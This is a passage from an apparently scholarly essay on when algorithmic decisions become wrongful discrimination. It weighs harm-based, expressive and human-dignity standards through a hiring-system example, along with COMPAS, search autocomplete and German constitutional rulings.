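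This answer works for many real cases, but its verdicts depend on facts that could easily have been different. If the 200 were well-paid expatriates with plenty of offers, moving rejections onto them would reduce the total harm and so be the better choice on this account, unless resentment or stigma added enough harm to outweigh the reduction. A poor native speaker would also have a stronger claim than a rich applicant with an accent, which suggests that a developer should look at people's circumstances rather than their group, but a hiring system has little information about their circumstances. Thomsen concedes that developers often won't know enough to minimise harm, and that trying to do so will often mean deliberately treating groups differently.

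Humiliation and stigma also depend on people discovering the disparity, so a secretive company would do less harm of this kind than an open one. Sahlgren (2020), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, encounters a similar problem with a theory based on respect, under which secret algorithmic discrimination may sometimes be morally neutral.

### Can degrading treatment be harmless?

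Lippert-Rasmussen himself discusses a troubling case in which the head of a German university in the 1930s refuses to promote an employee for being Jewish. The employee has to emigrate to the United States, where he ends up far better off. On the simple counterfactual test, the discrimination did not harm him, but few would deny that it wronged him.

Defenders of the harm-based account can reply that the head had every reason to expect harm, and that the good outcome was luck. They can also say that the act contributed to a persecution that harmed Jews on a vast scale, and that the man's position was good only compared with the further wrongs he would have suffered in Germany.

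Slavny and Parr therefore construct a case without these features. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, does not want dark-skinned students around her. She has read Lippert-Rasmussen and thinks it wrong to harm them, so she leaves their Cambridge applications alone and arranges extra places for them at Oxford, which they prefer. Nobody else loses a place. She hides what she is doing so well that people take her for a champion of racial equality. The applicants lose nothing, yet Slavny and Parr hold that Helen wrongs them because she acts from racial prejudice.

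Another of their cases resembles an output that a manager overrides. A firm's staff vote on whether to appoint a candidate, and one votes against her because of her skin colour, knowing that the others have already agreed to appoint her. His vote doesn't affect the result, but if he still wrongs her, a recommendation to reject the bookkeeper for her accent might also be objectionable even when the manager ignores it and hires her.

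Slavny and Parr also argue that even when an act does harm, the harm doesn't fully explain why the act is wrong. If Helen simply turned the applicants away and they found no place elsewhere, the harm would make her conduct worse. But most people would judge it wrong before hearing what became of the applicants.

### Is lowered standing a harm?

A defender of the harm-based account can reply that an affront to someone's dignity is itself a harm, even if she never learns of it. The idea that harm can be objective and need not be experienced allows for this. Slavny and Parr object that if every contemptuous motive or insulting meaning counts as a harm by definition, the claim that discrimination is wrong because it is harmful absorbs rival explanations and no longer excludes any of them. They also see a difference between Diane's case, in which something valuable is lost, and a prejudiced vote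 that has no effect.

The reply is partly right. Humiliation sets back a person's interests if it damages her confidence or makes her stop applying. Lowered standing does too, if other people actually think less of her and treat her accordingly. The bookkeeper doesn't have to see the comment for this to happen, since it is enough that the manager reads it and starts to discount what she says. But the reply does not cover a comment that changes nobody's opinion or conduct.

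One response to harmless cases is to deny that they are wrong. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines angrily sticking pins into a Justin Bieber doll, knowing that this won't harm the singer. He thinks this may be stupid but is hardly wrong, and sums up the intuition as "no harm, no wrong". Parr, in *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, agrees about the doll, but for a different reason. He thinks bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only if the act has some probability of affecting its target, though the effect need not be harmful. In his example, a law firm's hiring committee accepts an application from Marta, a Hispanic lawyer, but uses its contacts to get her a better offer elsewhere because its members do not want Hispanic colleagues. This affects Marta, and Parr thinks the committee wrongs her even though she benefits.

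Parr's condition handles Helen's case but seems to undermine his verdict on the prejudiced vote. The result was already settled, and the voter knew it, so the vote had no chance of affecting the candidate. Parr would have to give up that verdict or count being the subject of a vote as an effect, and the second option would make the condition easy to meet.

In *No Disrespect*, Thomsen doubts that Helen's case is as free of complicating factors as it looks. Separating students by skin colour could deepen racial divisions. Applicants might guess her motive and feel insulted, and if she deceives them to prevent this, the deception may be what bothers us. She also breaks the rules of her office and is plainly prejudiced. Thomsen suspects that readers notice some of these things and mistake their reaction for a judgement that her act is wrong.

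Thomsen supports the distinction between a bad act and a bad agent with the example of Adam, a student deciding whom to invite to a study group. Adam gives Fatima's interests less weight because she is Arabic, but he also enjoys Arabic company, and the two tendencies cancel out, so he invites her. Thomsen finds fault with Adam's character but not with the invitation. A variant of Helen's case tests the same distinction. In this version she has no prejudice and arranges the Oxford places to win a drunken bet that she can subvert the admissions process. If both versions seemed equally bad, her racism would not explain what is wrong with her conduct. But they do not seem quite equal, because in the bet version her university has the main complaint, while in the original the applicants seem to have one of their own. That favours Slavny and Parr, although such an artificial case is weak evidence.

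Even if they are right, their explanation fits the hiring system badly. They locate the wrong in the discriminator's motives and reasoning, and a program that composes comments about accents has no prejudice to act on. Sometimes a person behind it does, and a manager who chose the system to keep out foreigners would be in Helen's position or worse. But suppose nobody at the company or the vendor intended the remarks or was careless about them, and the system generates a jeering sentence about the bookkeeper, stores it for a week and deletes it unread. Someone might have opened the file that week, and that risk gave the company a harm-based reason to prevent such comments. If there was no such risk, the sentence harmed nobody and expressed nobody's contempt, so any remaining objection would have to rest on what the words mean.

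## Judging outputs by what they express

The expressive standard is a test of an output's meaning. An output is objectionable under this standard if it presents someone as having less worth than other people, even when that person loses nothing as a result. Hellman (2014) explains a version of the standard in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*. She first proposed that version in a 2008 book about discrimination by people and governments, and other writers have since applied it to algorithms.

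### When a distinction demeans

Hellman notes that people have to distinguish among one another all the time. In the United States, a driver must be at least sixteen, a lawyer must have passed the bar exam, and only poor people can get food stamps. None of this seems wrong, but distinctions can cause unease because most people also believe that everyone matters equally. Hellman argues that treating people differently fails to treat them as equals when it demeans them. To demean someone, an actor must express that the person is less worthy of concern or respect than others, and must have the power to put that person down.

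What a rule expresses depends on its social context. When Montgomery, Alabama, made Black passengers sit at the back of the bus, the rule expressed that they were inferior to white passengers. A school that seats teenagers at the back of its bus and the youngest children near the driver does not express that teenagers are inferior, because teenagers like sitting there and there is no wider pattern of denying them rights and opportunities.

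Hellman's other main example is the clothing rule at the Robben Island prison under apartheid. Black prisoners, including Nelson Mandela, had to wear short trousers, while prisoners from other racial categories could wear long ones. Boys wore shorts, so the rule gave grown men the status of children. Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, recalls Hellman's point that shorts were practical in the South African climate. The prisoners may even have been more comfortable in them, but the rule still demeaned them.

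Mandela wore the shorts the prison required without accepting what they implied about him, but his strength of mind does not excuse the prison. The rule would have demeaned him even if an official had chosen shorts only to save cloth. Hellman considers social meaning objective, in the sense that neither the person who makes a rule nor the person who lives under it has final authority over what it expresses. Someone has to interpret the practice in light of the surrounding culture, as a judge might.

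Hellman explains the power condition by comparing demeaning someone with giving an order. A boss who tells an employee to do something has given an order, even if the employee ignores it, but an employee who tells the boss what to do has only made a rude request. Similarly, someone without power can insult a person but cannot demean her. Power here means the ability to do things to the other person, such as dismiss or jail her. Hellman thinks this helps explain why the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hotels to turn away Black travellers but exempts people who let rooms in their own homes.

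Criticizing someone's abilities does not by itself demean her. A person who tells her that she sings badly can still believe that her interests count as much as anyone's. Hellman borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between *appraisal respect*, which is regard for a person's qualities, and *recognition respect*, which means giving proper weight to the fact that she is a person. Demeaning someone means failing to show her recognition respect.

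The bookkeeper's score of 38 misjudges her skill, but a low mark for bookkeeping does not rank her as a person. The comment, "Heavy accent, probably not capable of complex work," also looks like an appraisal, and the company could insist that it concerns only her ability. Context is needed to show that it demeans her. If employers where she lives have long treated a foreign accent as a sign of low intelligence and kept people who have one in menial jobs, the comment repeats that ranking of people with accents as inferior. In a country without such a history, the same words might be only a stupid inference.

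### Humiliation

Hellman wrote her essay in reply to the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman, who argues that racial segregation in American schools was wrong because it humiliated Black children. Ackerman defines humiliation as a face-to-face insult in which the victim goes along with an effort to deny her basic competence in some area of life. An automated comment that its subject never sees could not count as humiliation under this definition.

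Hellman has other reasons for rejecting humiliation as the standard. Rosa Parks defied the order to move to the back of a Montgomery bus, so on Ackerman's definition the order did not humiliate her, yet the city plainly wronged her. People can also humiliate others without trying to, as when a parent dances in front of a teenager's friends. Humiliation can even be a good thing. White Southerners complained that it was humiliating to have to associate with Black people as equals, and Hellman thinks this brought them down to their rightful status.

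The philosopher Avishai Margalit, whose approach Reinhardt considers close to Hellman's, uses the word differently. In *The Decent Society*, he counts behaviour or conditions as humiliating if they give a person a sound reason to regard her self-respect as injured. Parks and Mandela had such a reason, whatever they felt. The remaining difference is in focus, as Margalit starts from the reasons of the person on the receiving end, while Hellman starts from what the actor expressed and from what position. Both approaches can explain why the bookkeeper has a complaint about a comment she hasn't read, since she would have good reason to resent it if she knew about it.

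### Why the account suits algorithms

Every algorithm discriminates in the literal sense of telling cases apart. For example, a program that finds cars in photographs must separate cars from everything else. Reinhardt therefore looks for a test that identifies wrongful distinctions, and argues that Hellman's test has two advantages for automated decisions.

One advantage of judging outputs by what they express is that the affected person does not have to feel demeaned. People sometimes come to accept a low ranking of themselves, and people whom a system scores often do not know that it treats them differently from others. The other advantage is that nobody has to intend the insult. Reinhardt describes *emergent discrimination*, in which a learning system starts to treat a group worse because harmless-looking pieces of data combine in a way that even the developers did not intend. Under a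 theory that required hostile intent, there would be nothing wrong in such a case.

Reinhardt disagrees with Hellman that a speaker must have power over someone to demean her. In some cases she finds the condition redundant, because the history of a category such as race already shows who has had power over whom. In others she thinks it is false, because one person can demean another simply by failing to express the respect due to her. Suppose a stranger with no power over anyone finds the bookkeeper's recording online and posts the same remark about her accent. Hellman would call the post an insult, while Reinhardt could call it demeaning. On either view, the company's remark is worse because the company can refuse her a job. It may be best to treat power as a matter of degree. Hellman writes that a homeowner who turns away a Black traveller also denigrates him, though more quietly than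 a hotel would.

Reinhardt also denies that demeaning someone requires a comparison with others. She argues that the shorts would have demeaned the Black prisoners even if white prisoners had not received long trousers. That seems right, although a rule putting every prisoner in shorts would seem to belittle prisoners in general rather than Black people. Her point explains how a system that mocks every applicant's voice can demean each of them.

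In Reinhardt's view, Hellman appeals briefly to the moral equality of all persons but does not fully explain why demeaning people is wrong. Reinhardt turns instead to Immanuel Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, which includes a duty to respect others. This duty requires everyone to refrain from acts that deny "the dignity of humanity" in other people, but it does not require admiring them or feeling any particular way about them. Because each person has a rightful claim to this respect, fulfilling the duty earns no special merit.

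The argument gives the company a clear reason not to demean its applicants. It is harder to extend to software, which does not seem able to have duties. Reinhardt leaves open whether anyone could transfer the duty to technology, and whether bystanders who notice disrespectful treatment have a duty to respond.

### Does an insult need a victim who loses something?

Reinhardt lists Richard Arneson and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen among Hellman's critics. Lippert-Rasmussen, the main defender of the harm-based standard, rejects the idea that harm is irrelevant, and Arneson's "no harm, no wrong" suggests the same objection. Such a critic can say that the prison shorts matter because they were part of a regime that ruined lives, and that a rule about trousers would be trivial if it had no such effects.

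Hellman's discussion of Parks offers a reply to the critics. If the wrong lay in making someone feel inferior, Parks would have had less to complain about than a passenger who did feel inferior because of the order, since Parks kept her self-respect. Hellman thinks the city wronged both. The critics can answer that Parks suffered other harms, including her arrest. Because of those harms, the shorts case is a better test of Hellman's view than the bus case.

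The shorts expressed inferiority only because a racial hierarchy already existed. Similarly, sitting at the back of the bus carries no stigma for teenagers, because they have no comparable history of exclusion. The critics are right that past harm helps give an act its meaning, but that doesn't mean a demeaning act must do further harm to be wrong. A new prisoner could object to the shorts on his first morning, before they had affected him in any way.

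People also disagree about what a practice expresses. When California limited marriage to opposite-sex couples, a federal appeals court read the measure as a message that gay men and lesbians were of lesser worth. Supporters replied that it expressed a view about marriage. Hellman concedes that a law can disparage people without denying their equal worth, so her standard may require too much. She also concedes that some decisions express very little. For example, an employer who refuses to hire a disabled worker because adapting the workplace would be expensive may send no message.

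In response, Hellman adds that people can also express disrespect by giving too little weight to someone's interests in a decision that affects that person. A child who leaves dirty dishes for a parent coming home from work does this in a small way. When the decision concerns someone's chance to work or marry, Hellman thinks similar disregard can be serious enough to demean. She presents the idea as a sketch.

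With this addition, the expressive standard can cover the bookkeeper's score as well as the comment. A vendor that never tested its transcription module on accented speech gave too little weight to the interests of the 200 non-native speakers, even though none of the numbers in the output is insulting. The addition also makes the standard less clear, because it is hard to distinguish ordinary carelessness from demeaning disregard.

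### A risk score in court

Maeda (2021), in *アルゴリズムの判断はいつ差別になるのか* ("When does an algorithm's judgement become discrimination?"), applies Hellman's account to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending at the centre of the dispute over error rates. Maeda uses three conditions drawn from Hellman to try to settle whether COMPAS discriminates wrongfully, which the competing measures of fairness could not do.

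The *convention* condition concerns how closely a practice resembles earlier ones that branded a group as inferior. Maeda compares COMPAS with racial profiling, in which police stop and search people because of their race and so treat Black people as likely criminals. COMPAS does not use race as an input, but its 137 questions cover topics such as housing, education, friends and crimes by family members, and its ratings correlate with race. Maeda concludes that COMPAS continues the old association between being Black and being dangerous.

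The *expression* condition is about what the score conveys. A criminal court is supposed to sentence people for what they did. Maeda argues that a score based partly on someone's background shifts attention to who the defendant is, which would be objectionable even if it had no link to race. Because the shift also affects defendants unequally by race, Maeda holds that it denies the equal worth of Black defendants.

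The *hierarchy* condition is Hellman's requirement of power, and Maeda has to show that software can meet it. A station's ticket barrier already directs people without anyone giving them an order, by closing on passengers who have too little credit. If it closed on passengers of one race instead, people would call it discriminatory. COMPAS has far more authority than a barrier, because when a judge uses it in sentencing, it partly stands in for the judge, and therefore for the state.

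Maeda's argument about authority is stronger than the argument about expression. Defendants of every race answer the questions about family and friends, and a statistical link between scores and race is not by itself a message. Many accurate medical forecasts differ between racial groups without demeaning anyone. If a COMPAS score does demean Black defendants, that is largely because a court uses it to help decide how long they spend in prison, in a country with a long history of treating Black people as criminals. Maeda notes that people rarely object when the same tool helps to plan rehabilitation, which suggests that much of a score's meaning comes from how it is used.

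### Suggestions in a search box

A search engine's suggestions about a group reach people it has not scored or ranked. McClure and Wald (2022) recall in *Algorithmic Microaggressions* that in 2016 Google suggested "are Jews evil?" to users who typed "are Jews". Google changed its algorithm to prevent this, but two years later a journalist still found completions such as "feminists are sexist".

McClure and Wald classify these suggestions as *microaggressions*, small slights that communicate demeaning or exclusionary messages about marginalised groups. A single one is easy to dismiss, but a lifetime of them can do serious harm. McClure and Wald compare online microaggressions to a workplace wall of portraits of past leaders, all of them white. The wall can communicate an exclusionary message even if no one person planned it and no member of the excluded group is there to see it. White employees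 also learn from it to picture leaders as white.

They distinguish two types of microaggression. *Stereotyping* occurs when a system learns prejudices from its training data, as autocompletion did. *Erasure* occurs when the data contain too few examples of a group, so the product works badly for that group. One study found that facial recognition systems made errors on up to 34.7% of Black women's faces, compared with 0.8% of white men's. The hiring company's transcription module is another example of erasure.

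The argument draws on the harm-based standard whenever it relies on damage that builds up over time. But repetition also affects meaning. One ugly suggestion could be a fluke, while repeated ones convey which groups users may treat as suspect. The power condition fits less well, because a search engine cannot dismiss or jail anyone. Its influence comes from reaching many people, and Hellman's examples of power do not settle whether that is enough to meet the condition.

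### Looking for the prejudice

Hellman's account does not suit anyone who thinks disrespect has to come from somebody's mind. Maeda describes two theories that take this view. Larry Alexander locates the wrong of discrimination in the discriminator's prejudice or ill will. Benjamin Eidelson proposes a broader account based on deliberation, which considers the discriminator's attitudes and conduct together.

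Maeda argues against Alexander that people can discriminate without ill will. For example, an employer may avoid hiring women merely because women, on average, leave the job sooner. The objection is weaker against Eidelson, since someone can deliberate badly without being hostile.

Software neither bears ill will nor deliberates about anyone's interests, so the bookkeeper's complaint must be about a person under both theories. That person is easier to identify under the deliberation theory, because it may cover a vendor that never considered how its product would describe people like her. If everyone involved took reasonable care, it is hard to identify who disrespected her under either theory.

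This result is not absurd. If the wind blew fallen leaves into the shape of an insult, nobody would have demeaned the person who walked past. Anyone who thinks the comment demeans the bookkeeper even if it has no prejudiced author must explain how the comment differs from the leaves.

### The company as speaker

One explanation is that the company speaks through its system, just as the city of Montgomery spoke through its seating rule, whatever individual officials felt about it. Maeda similarly claims that COMPAS stands in for the judge and the state.

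Technology companies often reply that their systems only reflect prejudices already present in society. McClure and Wald answer that no way of organising information is neutral. Someone has to define relevance before a search engine can rank pages, and a design that favours ease of use over accuracy serves the people it fits best and exposes others to more errors. McClure and Wald also adopt a comparison with working animals, whose trainers and users are often responsible for what the animals do even though they do not fully control them.

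The comparison easily fits the bookkeeper's case. Her prospective employer chose a system that writes comments and gave the manager its comment as part of her assessment. The manager will read it as information the company considers relevant to her application. The company would also be answerable for a standard rejection letter that no current employee remembers drafting. It meets the power condition too, because it decides who gets the job.

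The explanation is weaker for isolated outputs, which a company may not endorse in the way a city endorses a seating rule it adopts and enforces every day. If a system that normally produces ordinary summaries returns one jeering sentence, and the manager deletes it and reports the fault, the company has disowned the sentence. The company may still have been negligent in using the system, which is a different charge from showing contempt.

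### The system as speaker

In *AI Romance and Misogyny*, Holdier and Weirich argue more boldly that some systems are speakers themselves. They discuss chatbots that play a romantic partner, usually a woman. The user can choose her name, looks and personality, and she never tires of him or rejects him. They argue that this design treats intimate partners as things that people can own and replace, and that the system thereby ranks real women as inferior and licenses their oppression.

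Their claim does not depend on the chatbot being conscious, or on its users treating women worse afterwards. They compare the chatbot to racist propaganda, which does an injustice to the people it caricatures even if no viewer acts on it. They also grant that a chatbot's individual sentences may not generally count as speech. In their view, the framework within which the conversation takes place communicates the message.

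In the hiring case, this approach shifts attention from the comment to the system's design. Suppose the vendor built a field labelled "manner of speaking" that feeds into a judgement of every applicant's intelligence. The design would then rank people by how they speak, even in interviews where the field stayed empty. If the system was only supposed to summarise each interview, the design didn't call for the remark about the accent, so an argument about the design has little bearing on it.

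Calling the system a speaker also invites the company to blame the system. Holdier and Weirich think their account instead helps close the gap in responsibility for what AI does. That seems possible only if the people who build and sell the system answer for what it communicates, and their account then comes close to treating the company as the speaker.

### The output as an act

Corvi and colleagues treat an output as a speech act and separate the act from its effects. Many theories of speech acts explain meaning by what the speaker intends, but Corvi and colleagues reject these theories for language systems, which have no intentions. They hold instead that an output's meaning depends on how a human reader takes it, guided by the ordinary conventions of language. On this view, the comment differs from the leaves because a manager would read the comment as an assessment, while a passer-by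 would take the leaves for a coincidence.

They define three kinds of act that can reinforce a harmful social hierarchy. The examples in the table adapt their definitions to the hiring case.

| Act | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Describes members of a group as alike and different from others, and treats the trait as a mark of truly belonging to the group | "People with that accent are always timid." |
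| Demeaning | Disempowers a group, or a person because of her group, by setting it apart from others, without treating a trait as a mark of belonging | "Heavy accent, probably not capable of complex work." |
| Erasure | Disempowers a group by denying its existence or ignoring differences that matter | "Non-native speakers are just like everyone else, so they need no allowances." |

Erasure here is something a sentence does, whereas McClure and Wald use the word for technology that fails a group. The demeaning category covers more than open abuse. It includes calling people diseased or childish, and praise that reduces them to one admirable trait, such as bravery in hardship. A comment that the bookkeeper "copes so bravely with English" could count as demeaning, though a manager might find it kind.

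A sentence that mentions a group reinforces a hierarchy only if it also does something like presenting the ranking as right, giving a reason for it or encouraging people to act on it. A question about where the gay residents of a town like to meet brings a hierarchy to mind without supporting it. The comment about the bookkeeper offers her accent as a reason to doubt her ability, so it reinforces a hierarchy if "heavy accent" marks her as a member of a group that people already rank low.

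Corvi and colleagues put insults unrelated to any broad social group in a separate category, "harms of individual characterization". An example would be a system mocking a native speaker for his squeaky voice. They leave it to whoever measures harmful outputs to decide whether to include such cases.

This view of meaning is hard to reconcile with Corvi and colleagues' claim that an output does its harm as soon as the system generates it, since no one has read it yet. They could reply that a sentence means whatever a competent reader would take it to mean. That is plausible for the words themselves, since a letter in a locked drawer can be offensive before anyone opens it, but less plausible for the act of insulting someone, which the writer has not yet done.

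Hellman's account can fill this gap because it requires both a degrading message and an actor with power. The comment conventionally means that the bookkeeper ranks below other people, and the company backs that ranking with its authority by giving the comment to the manager. On this combined view, the company demeans her even if the manager disagrees with the comment and invites her to an interview, just as the city of Montgomery demeaned Rosa Parks even though she defied it.

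If the system deletes the comment unread, the company has kept a demeaning sentence about her but has not addressed it to anyone. She might still object, as an employee might object to a contemptuous note in her personnel file. It is hard to tell whether she would be objecting to the note itself or to the chance that somebody would have read it. Hellman's examples give little help here, because seating rules and prison uniforms are visible to everyone.

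## Judging outputs by human dignity

*Human dignity* is the equal worth of every person, which rules out treating anyone as a mere object. Under this standard, an output degrades someone when an organisation uses it to treat them as an item to sort rather than a person with their own life to lead. This can happen even when the output is polite, accurate and in their favour. If the hiring company deleted the comment about the bookkeeper's accent and corrected her score, she might still object that nobody had considered her.

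### Kant's formula of humanity

The idea comes largely from Immanuel Kant. Reinhardt used Kant's duty of respect to explain why demeaning people is wrong. In his *formula of humanity*, from 1785, Kant tells us to treat every person "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". A company uses its bookkeepers to get its accounts done, and they use the company to earn a living. The word "merely" permits this as long as each side also respects the other's goals and choices.

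*Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) draws on two philosophers who turn the formula into a test of consent. Peter Schaber holds that we use someone merely as a means if we treat her in a way she could have no good reason to accept. Christine Korsgaard asks whether the person is able to consent at all. Coercion and deception fail her test because the victim has no chance to choose the end. If the company told applicants that it was only checking their microphones and then scored their answers, they could not have consented to the scoring.

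Neither version rules out automation itself. An applicant could reasonably accept a scoring system that identifies good bookkeepers more reliably than a tired manager does, but refuse one that transcribes her speech incorrectly.

Kant linked the formula of humanity to dignity less closely than lawyers later did. Von der Pfordten (2009), in *On the Dignity of Man in Kant*, observes that the 1785 work discusses dignity at some length but does not attach it to that formula.

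### The object formula and the subject formula

Germany's post-war constitution, the Basic Law, declares human dignity inviolable, and the Federal Constitutional Court has used two formulas to interpret this. Under its *object formula*, associated with the jurist Günter Dürig, the state may not make a person a mere object of its actions. The court has doubted that so general a formula can settle particular cases, since people must often obey laws that take no account of their interests. Its narrower *subject formula* prohibits treatment that fundamentally calls into question a person's standing as a subject by failing to respect the value she has for her own sake.

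The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) concerned the *microcensus*, a compulsory survey of one per cent of the population. A district office had fined a woman 100 marks for refusing to answer it. She objected to questions about holidays, such as where people went and where they stayed. The judges held that the state would violate human dignity by forcibly registering and cataloguing someone's entire personality, even in anonymous statistics. But they allowed the holiday questions because these concerned conduct in the outside world rather than intimate matters.

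In 1983 the West German government was planning a census of the whole population, and many people feared that computers would combine the answers into personality profiles. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) recognised a right to *informational self-determination*, which lets people decide, in principle, who may have their personal data and for what. The judges reasoned that no data is insignificant once it can be processed automatically, because trivial facts become revealing when combined, and that people who cannot tell who knows what about them may stay away from protests. They wanted clear limits on processing so that nobody became a "mere information object". They upheld most of the census, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down the rules that let officials check the answers against local registers and pass individual records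 to other authorities.

A case about hijacked aircraft shows how this standard differs from one based on harm. A German law allowed the armed forces to shoot down a plane that someone intended to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) that the state may not do this when innocent people are on board. Defenders of the law had argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. If so, the shooting would barely harm them under the counterfactual test. The judges answered that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live. They also rejected the idea that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it treats people as part of a thing.

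If only the attackers were on board, shooting the plane down would not violate their dignity, because the state would be treating them as subjects responsible for their own plan, which they could abandon at any moment. If passengers were also on board, the state would be treating those passengers as objects.

Sorting applicants raises a similar problem when a person is penalized for other people's mistakes. This happens if an applicant's score drops because she sounds like earlier applicants who did badly, rather than because of her own mistakes on a bookkeeping test.

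### Five ways that sorting can violate dignity

Orwat applies the German decisions to algorithms and identifies several factors that can make sorting people a violation of their dignity. The most familiar is severe discrimination, especially by ethnicity, gender or disability, in matters on which people depend, such as welfare benefits or asylum. Wide use of a system adds to the severity. If every accounting firm in a region bought the same interview system, even a modest error rate could keep someone from working as an accountant there. Feedback can also make a classification hard to escape. When police patrol the streets where a system predicts crime, they record more crime there, and if the system learns from those records, residents cannot change how it classifies them by behaving well.

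Another factor is *judging individuals by group statistics*. An airline might use a pilot's age as a stand-in for the ability to fly, because checking a birth date costs less than testing each pilot. Orwat considers this ethically problematic whether or not the result is unequal. Machine learning makes it worse because the categories often come from data about other people, like the 1,000 earlier applicants whose answers trained the hiring example's evaluation module. Learned categories are also harder for the public to debate than an age limit, because often nobody outside the developer can say what they consist of.

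*Profiles that define a person from outside* come closest to the cataloguing that worried the court. Some developers claim their systems can infer emotions, character or political views from faces, voices or online posts. Orwat worries that an organisation's picture of someone displaces her own account of who she is. Greater accuracy does not solve this, because an almost complete profile leaves her even less room to present herself.

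According to Orwat, an organisation can appeal to people's consent only if they give it voluntarily, understand what they are agreeing to and are capable of deciding. An applicant who must accept the video interview or forgo the job has little choice, and she cannot foresee what a system will infer from her voice. Orwat also reports philosophical doubts about whether consent can excuse treatment that is already disrespectful.

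The last factor is *growing dominance*. When an organisation writes its rules into software, there is no longer a clerk who can listen to an explanation and make an exception. Platforms that people cannot easily leave, and systems that detect their weaknesses, increase the imbalance of power. Dominance also affects whether the court's formulas, which restrain the state, can apply to the hiring company, which is private. Orwat cites a 2019 decision in which the court said that fundamental rights can bind a private company almost as tightly as the state if its position is similarly dominant. An ordinary employer is far less dominant than that, though a vendor that screened applicants for a whole industry might qualify.

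Orwat does not say how much of any factor amounts to a violation. He discusses two lawyers, Mario Martini and David Nink, who offer a clearer test. In their view, analysing someone's data does not in itself deny that she is a subject. An automated decision does so only if it has adverse consequences for her and gives her no proper way to defend herself. The company could therefore respect the bookkeeper by telling her about the 38, explaining the main reasons and letting her respond. If she saw the transcript, she could quickly point out the garbled answers. Orwat fears that such procedures put the burden on the affected person, who must first discover the decision and then justify a request for review. He has the same worry about the European right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, which lawmakers created partly to protect dignity.

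### What it takes to treat someone as an individual

Predicting something about a person from evidence requires some belief about what such evidence usually indicates. A trained interviewer who hears a hesitant answer and suspects weak knowledge is relying on what hesitation meant in other applicants. People who complain about group statistics seem to assume that someone could judge the bookkeeper purely on her own merits, without any such belief. Orwat acknowledges that human decision-makers generalise too, so replacing the system with a manager would not end the practice.

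Benjamin Eidelson, who traces the wrong of discrimination to faulty deliberation, offers a more workable requirement. According to Orwat, Eidelson sets two conditions for treating someone as an individual. The decision-maker must give proper weight to evidence of how the person has shaped her own life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available. The decision-maker must also not disparage her ability to choose for herself when judging what she will choose.

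Suppose the system scores the bookkeeper's voice but ignores her years of keeping accounts, although her CV is on file. That breaches the first condition, because she shaped her career much more than her accent. Suppose it also marks her down because women her age often leave within two years. That prediction may be sound on average, but it comes close to breaching the second condition because it treats her decision to stay or leave as already settled.

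Eidelson's conditions allow considerable use of statistics. The philosopher Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), is less accommodating: "I deserve a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She argues that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is too strong. If a doctor knows that a drug helps nine in ten people with a patient's condition, that should affect the patient's treatment. But a careful human can also consider facts nobody planned for, such as a year the bookkeeper spent rescuing a charity's finances, which the form doesn't ask about.

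The more a company tries to treat applicants as individuals, the more data it must collect about how they have shaped their lives, and the closer it gets to the profiles that the court warned against. Orwat proposes letting people control their own data and having human decision-makers ask for anything else that is relevant.

### When the result would be the same

Susienka argues that letting an AI system sentence a defendant degrades her, even if the system gives her four years in prison, four years is the right sentence, and a judge would have given the same. She appeals to what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is owed to people simply as persons. When a decision seriously affects someone's life, Susienka thinks this respect requires a human being to *bear the moral weight*. That person must endorse the judgement as right for this defendant, knowing what it will do to her.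 An AI system cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability, and an official who merely reads out the system's result does not do it either.

Susienka adds that the arrangement degrades the people who should have judged. They give up responsibility for themselves and their society, and their capacity for moral judgement weakens. A judge who has to pass sentence keeps facing the question of whether the law is good, while a system applying the same law does not. De Groot's *AI-infused decisions* (2019) similarly describes dignity as mutual, so people who withhold humane treatment from others diminish their own dignity.

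This second half of the argument is weaker. Judges who hand over their work may well lose skill and a sense of responsibility, but this is a prediction about habits, and Susienka herself expects the damage to be less acute in a single case. It is also odd to say that someone who avoids a duty has degraded herself. The more natural criticism is that she has let someone else down.

The first half depends heavily on the kind of decision. It is most convincing in court, because a judge who sentences a defendant also blames her on behalf of the community, to her face, after hearing what she has to say. If a system produces the same prison term, she loses her liberty without anyone having taken responsibility for condemning her.

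A doctor's work is more mixed. A patient loses nothing when an AI system reads her scan correctly, and a doctor who refused to use a system that reads scans better than she does would be failing in her duty of care. Deciding to stop treatment is different. Susienka mentions patients who are denied coverage for treatment that could save their lives. Such a patient can reasonably want the refusal to come from someone who understands what it means, and to hear it from that person. A doctor can rely on the system to read the scan and still take responsibility for the decision about treatment.

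The argument is weaker for hiring. Susienka relies on duties that come with particular relationships, and the company has no relationship with its 1,000 applicants comparable to a doctor's with a patient. She expects the decisions most in need of protection to concern liberty, health and relationships. Failing an automatically marked arithmetic test is disappointing but hardly an affront. A manager who skimmed an applicant's recording for twenty seconds wouldn't be bearing any moral weight either.

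Yet a decision in an applicant's favour can degrade her. Suppose the system secretly infers from the bookkeeper's voice that she is timid and unlikely to ask for a raise, and the company invites her to an interview for that reason. The inference is accurate, and she wanted the interview. She could still complain that the company searched her for a weakness it could use, without giving her a chance to refuse. The company has treated her merely as a means, both by Korsgaard's test and in the ordinary sense. But a human interviewer with the same secret checklist would wrong her just as much, so the example gives no special reason to prefer human decisions.

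### When the human would do worse

The assumption that a person and a machine would reach identical results is convenient but may not hold. Susienka acknowledges the opposing view that, given human bias and error, people may do one another a disservice by *not* turning to the machine. In the hiring case, insisting on the hurried manager instead of the repaired system would deny six more suitable people an interview, and it would be hard to persuade them that the worse assessment was more respectful. Respecting a person includes taking care to judge her accurately. In a criminal court, carelessness about accuracy can lead to someone losing years to prison.

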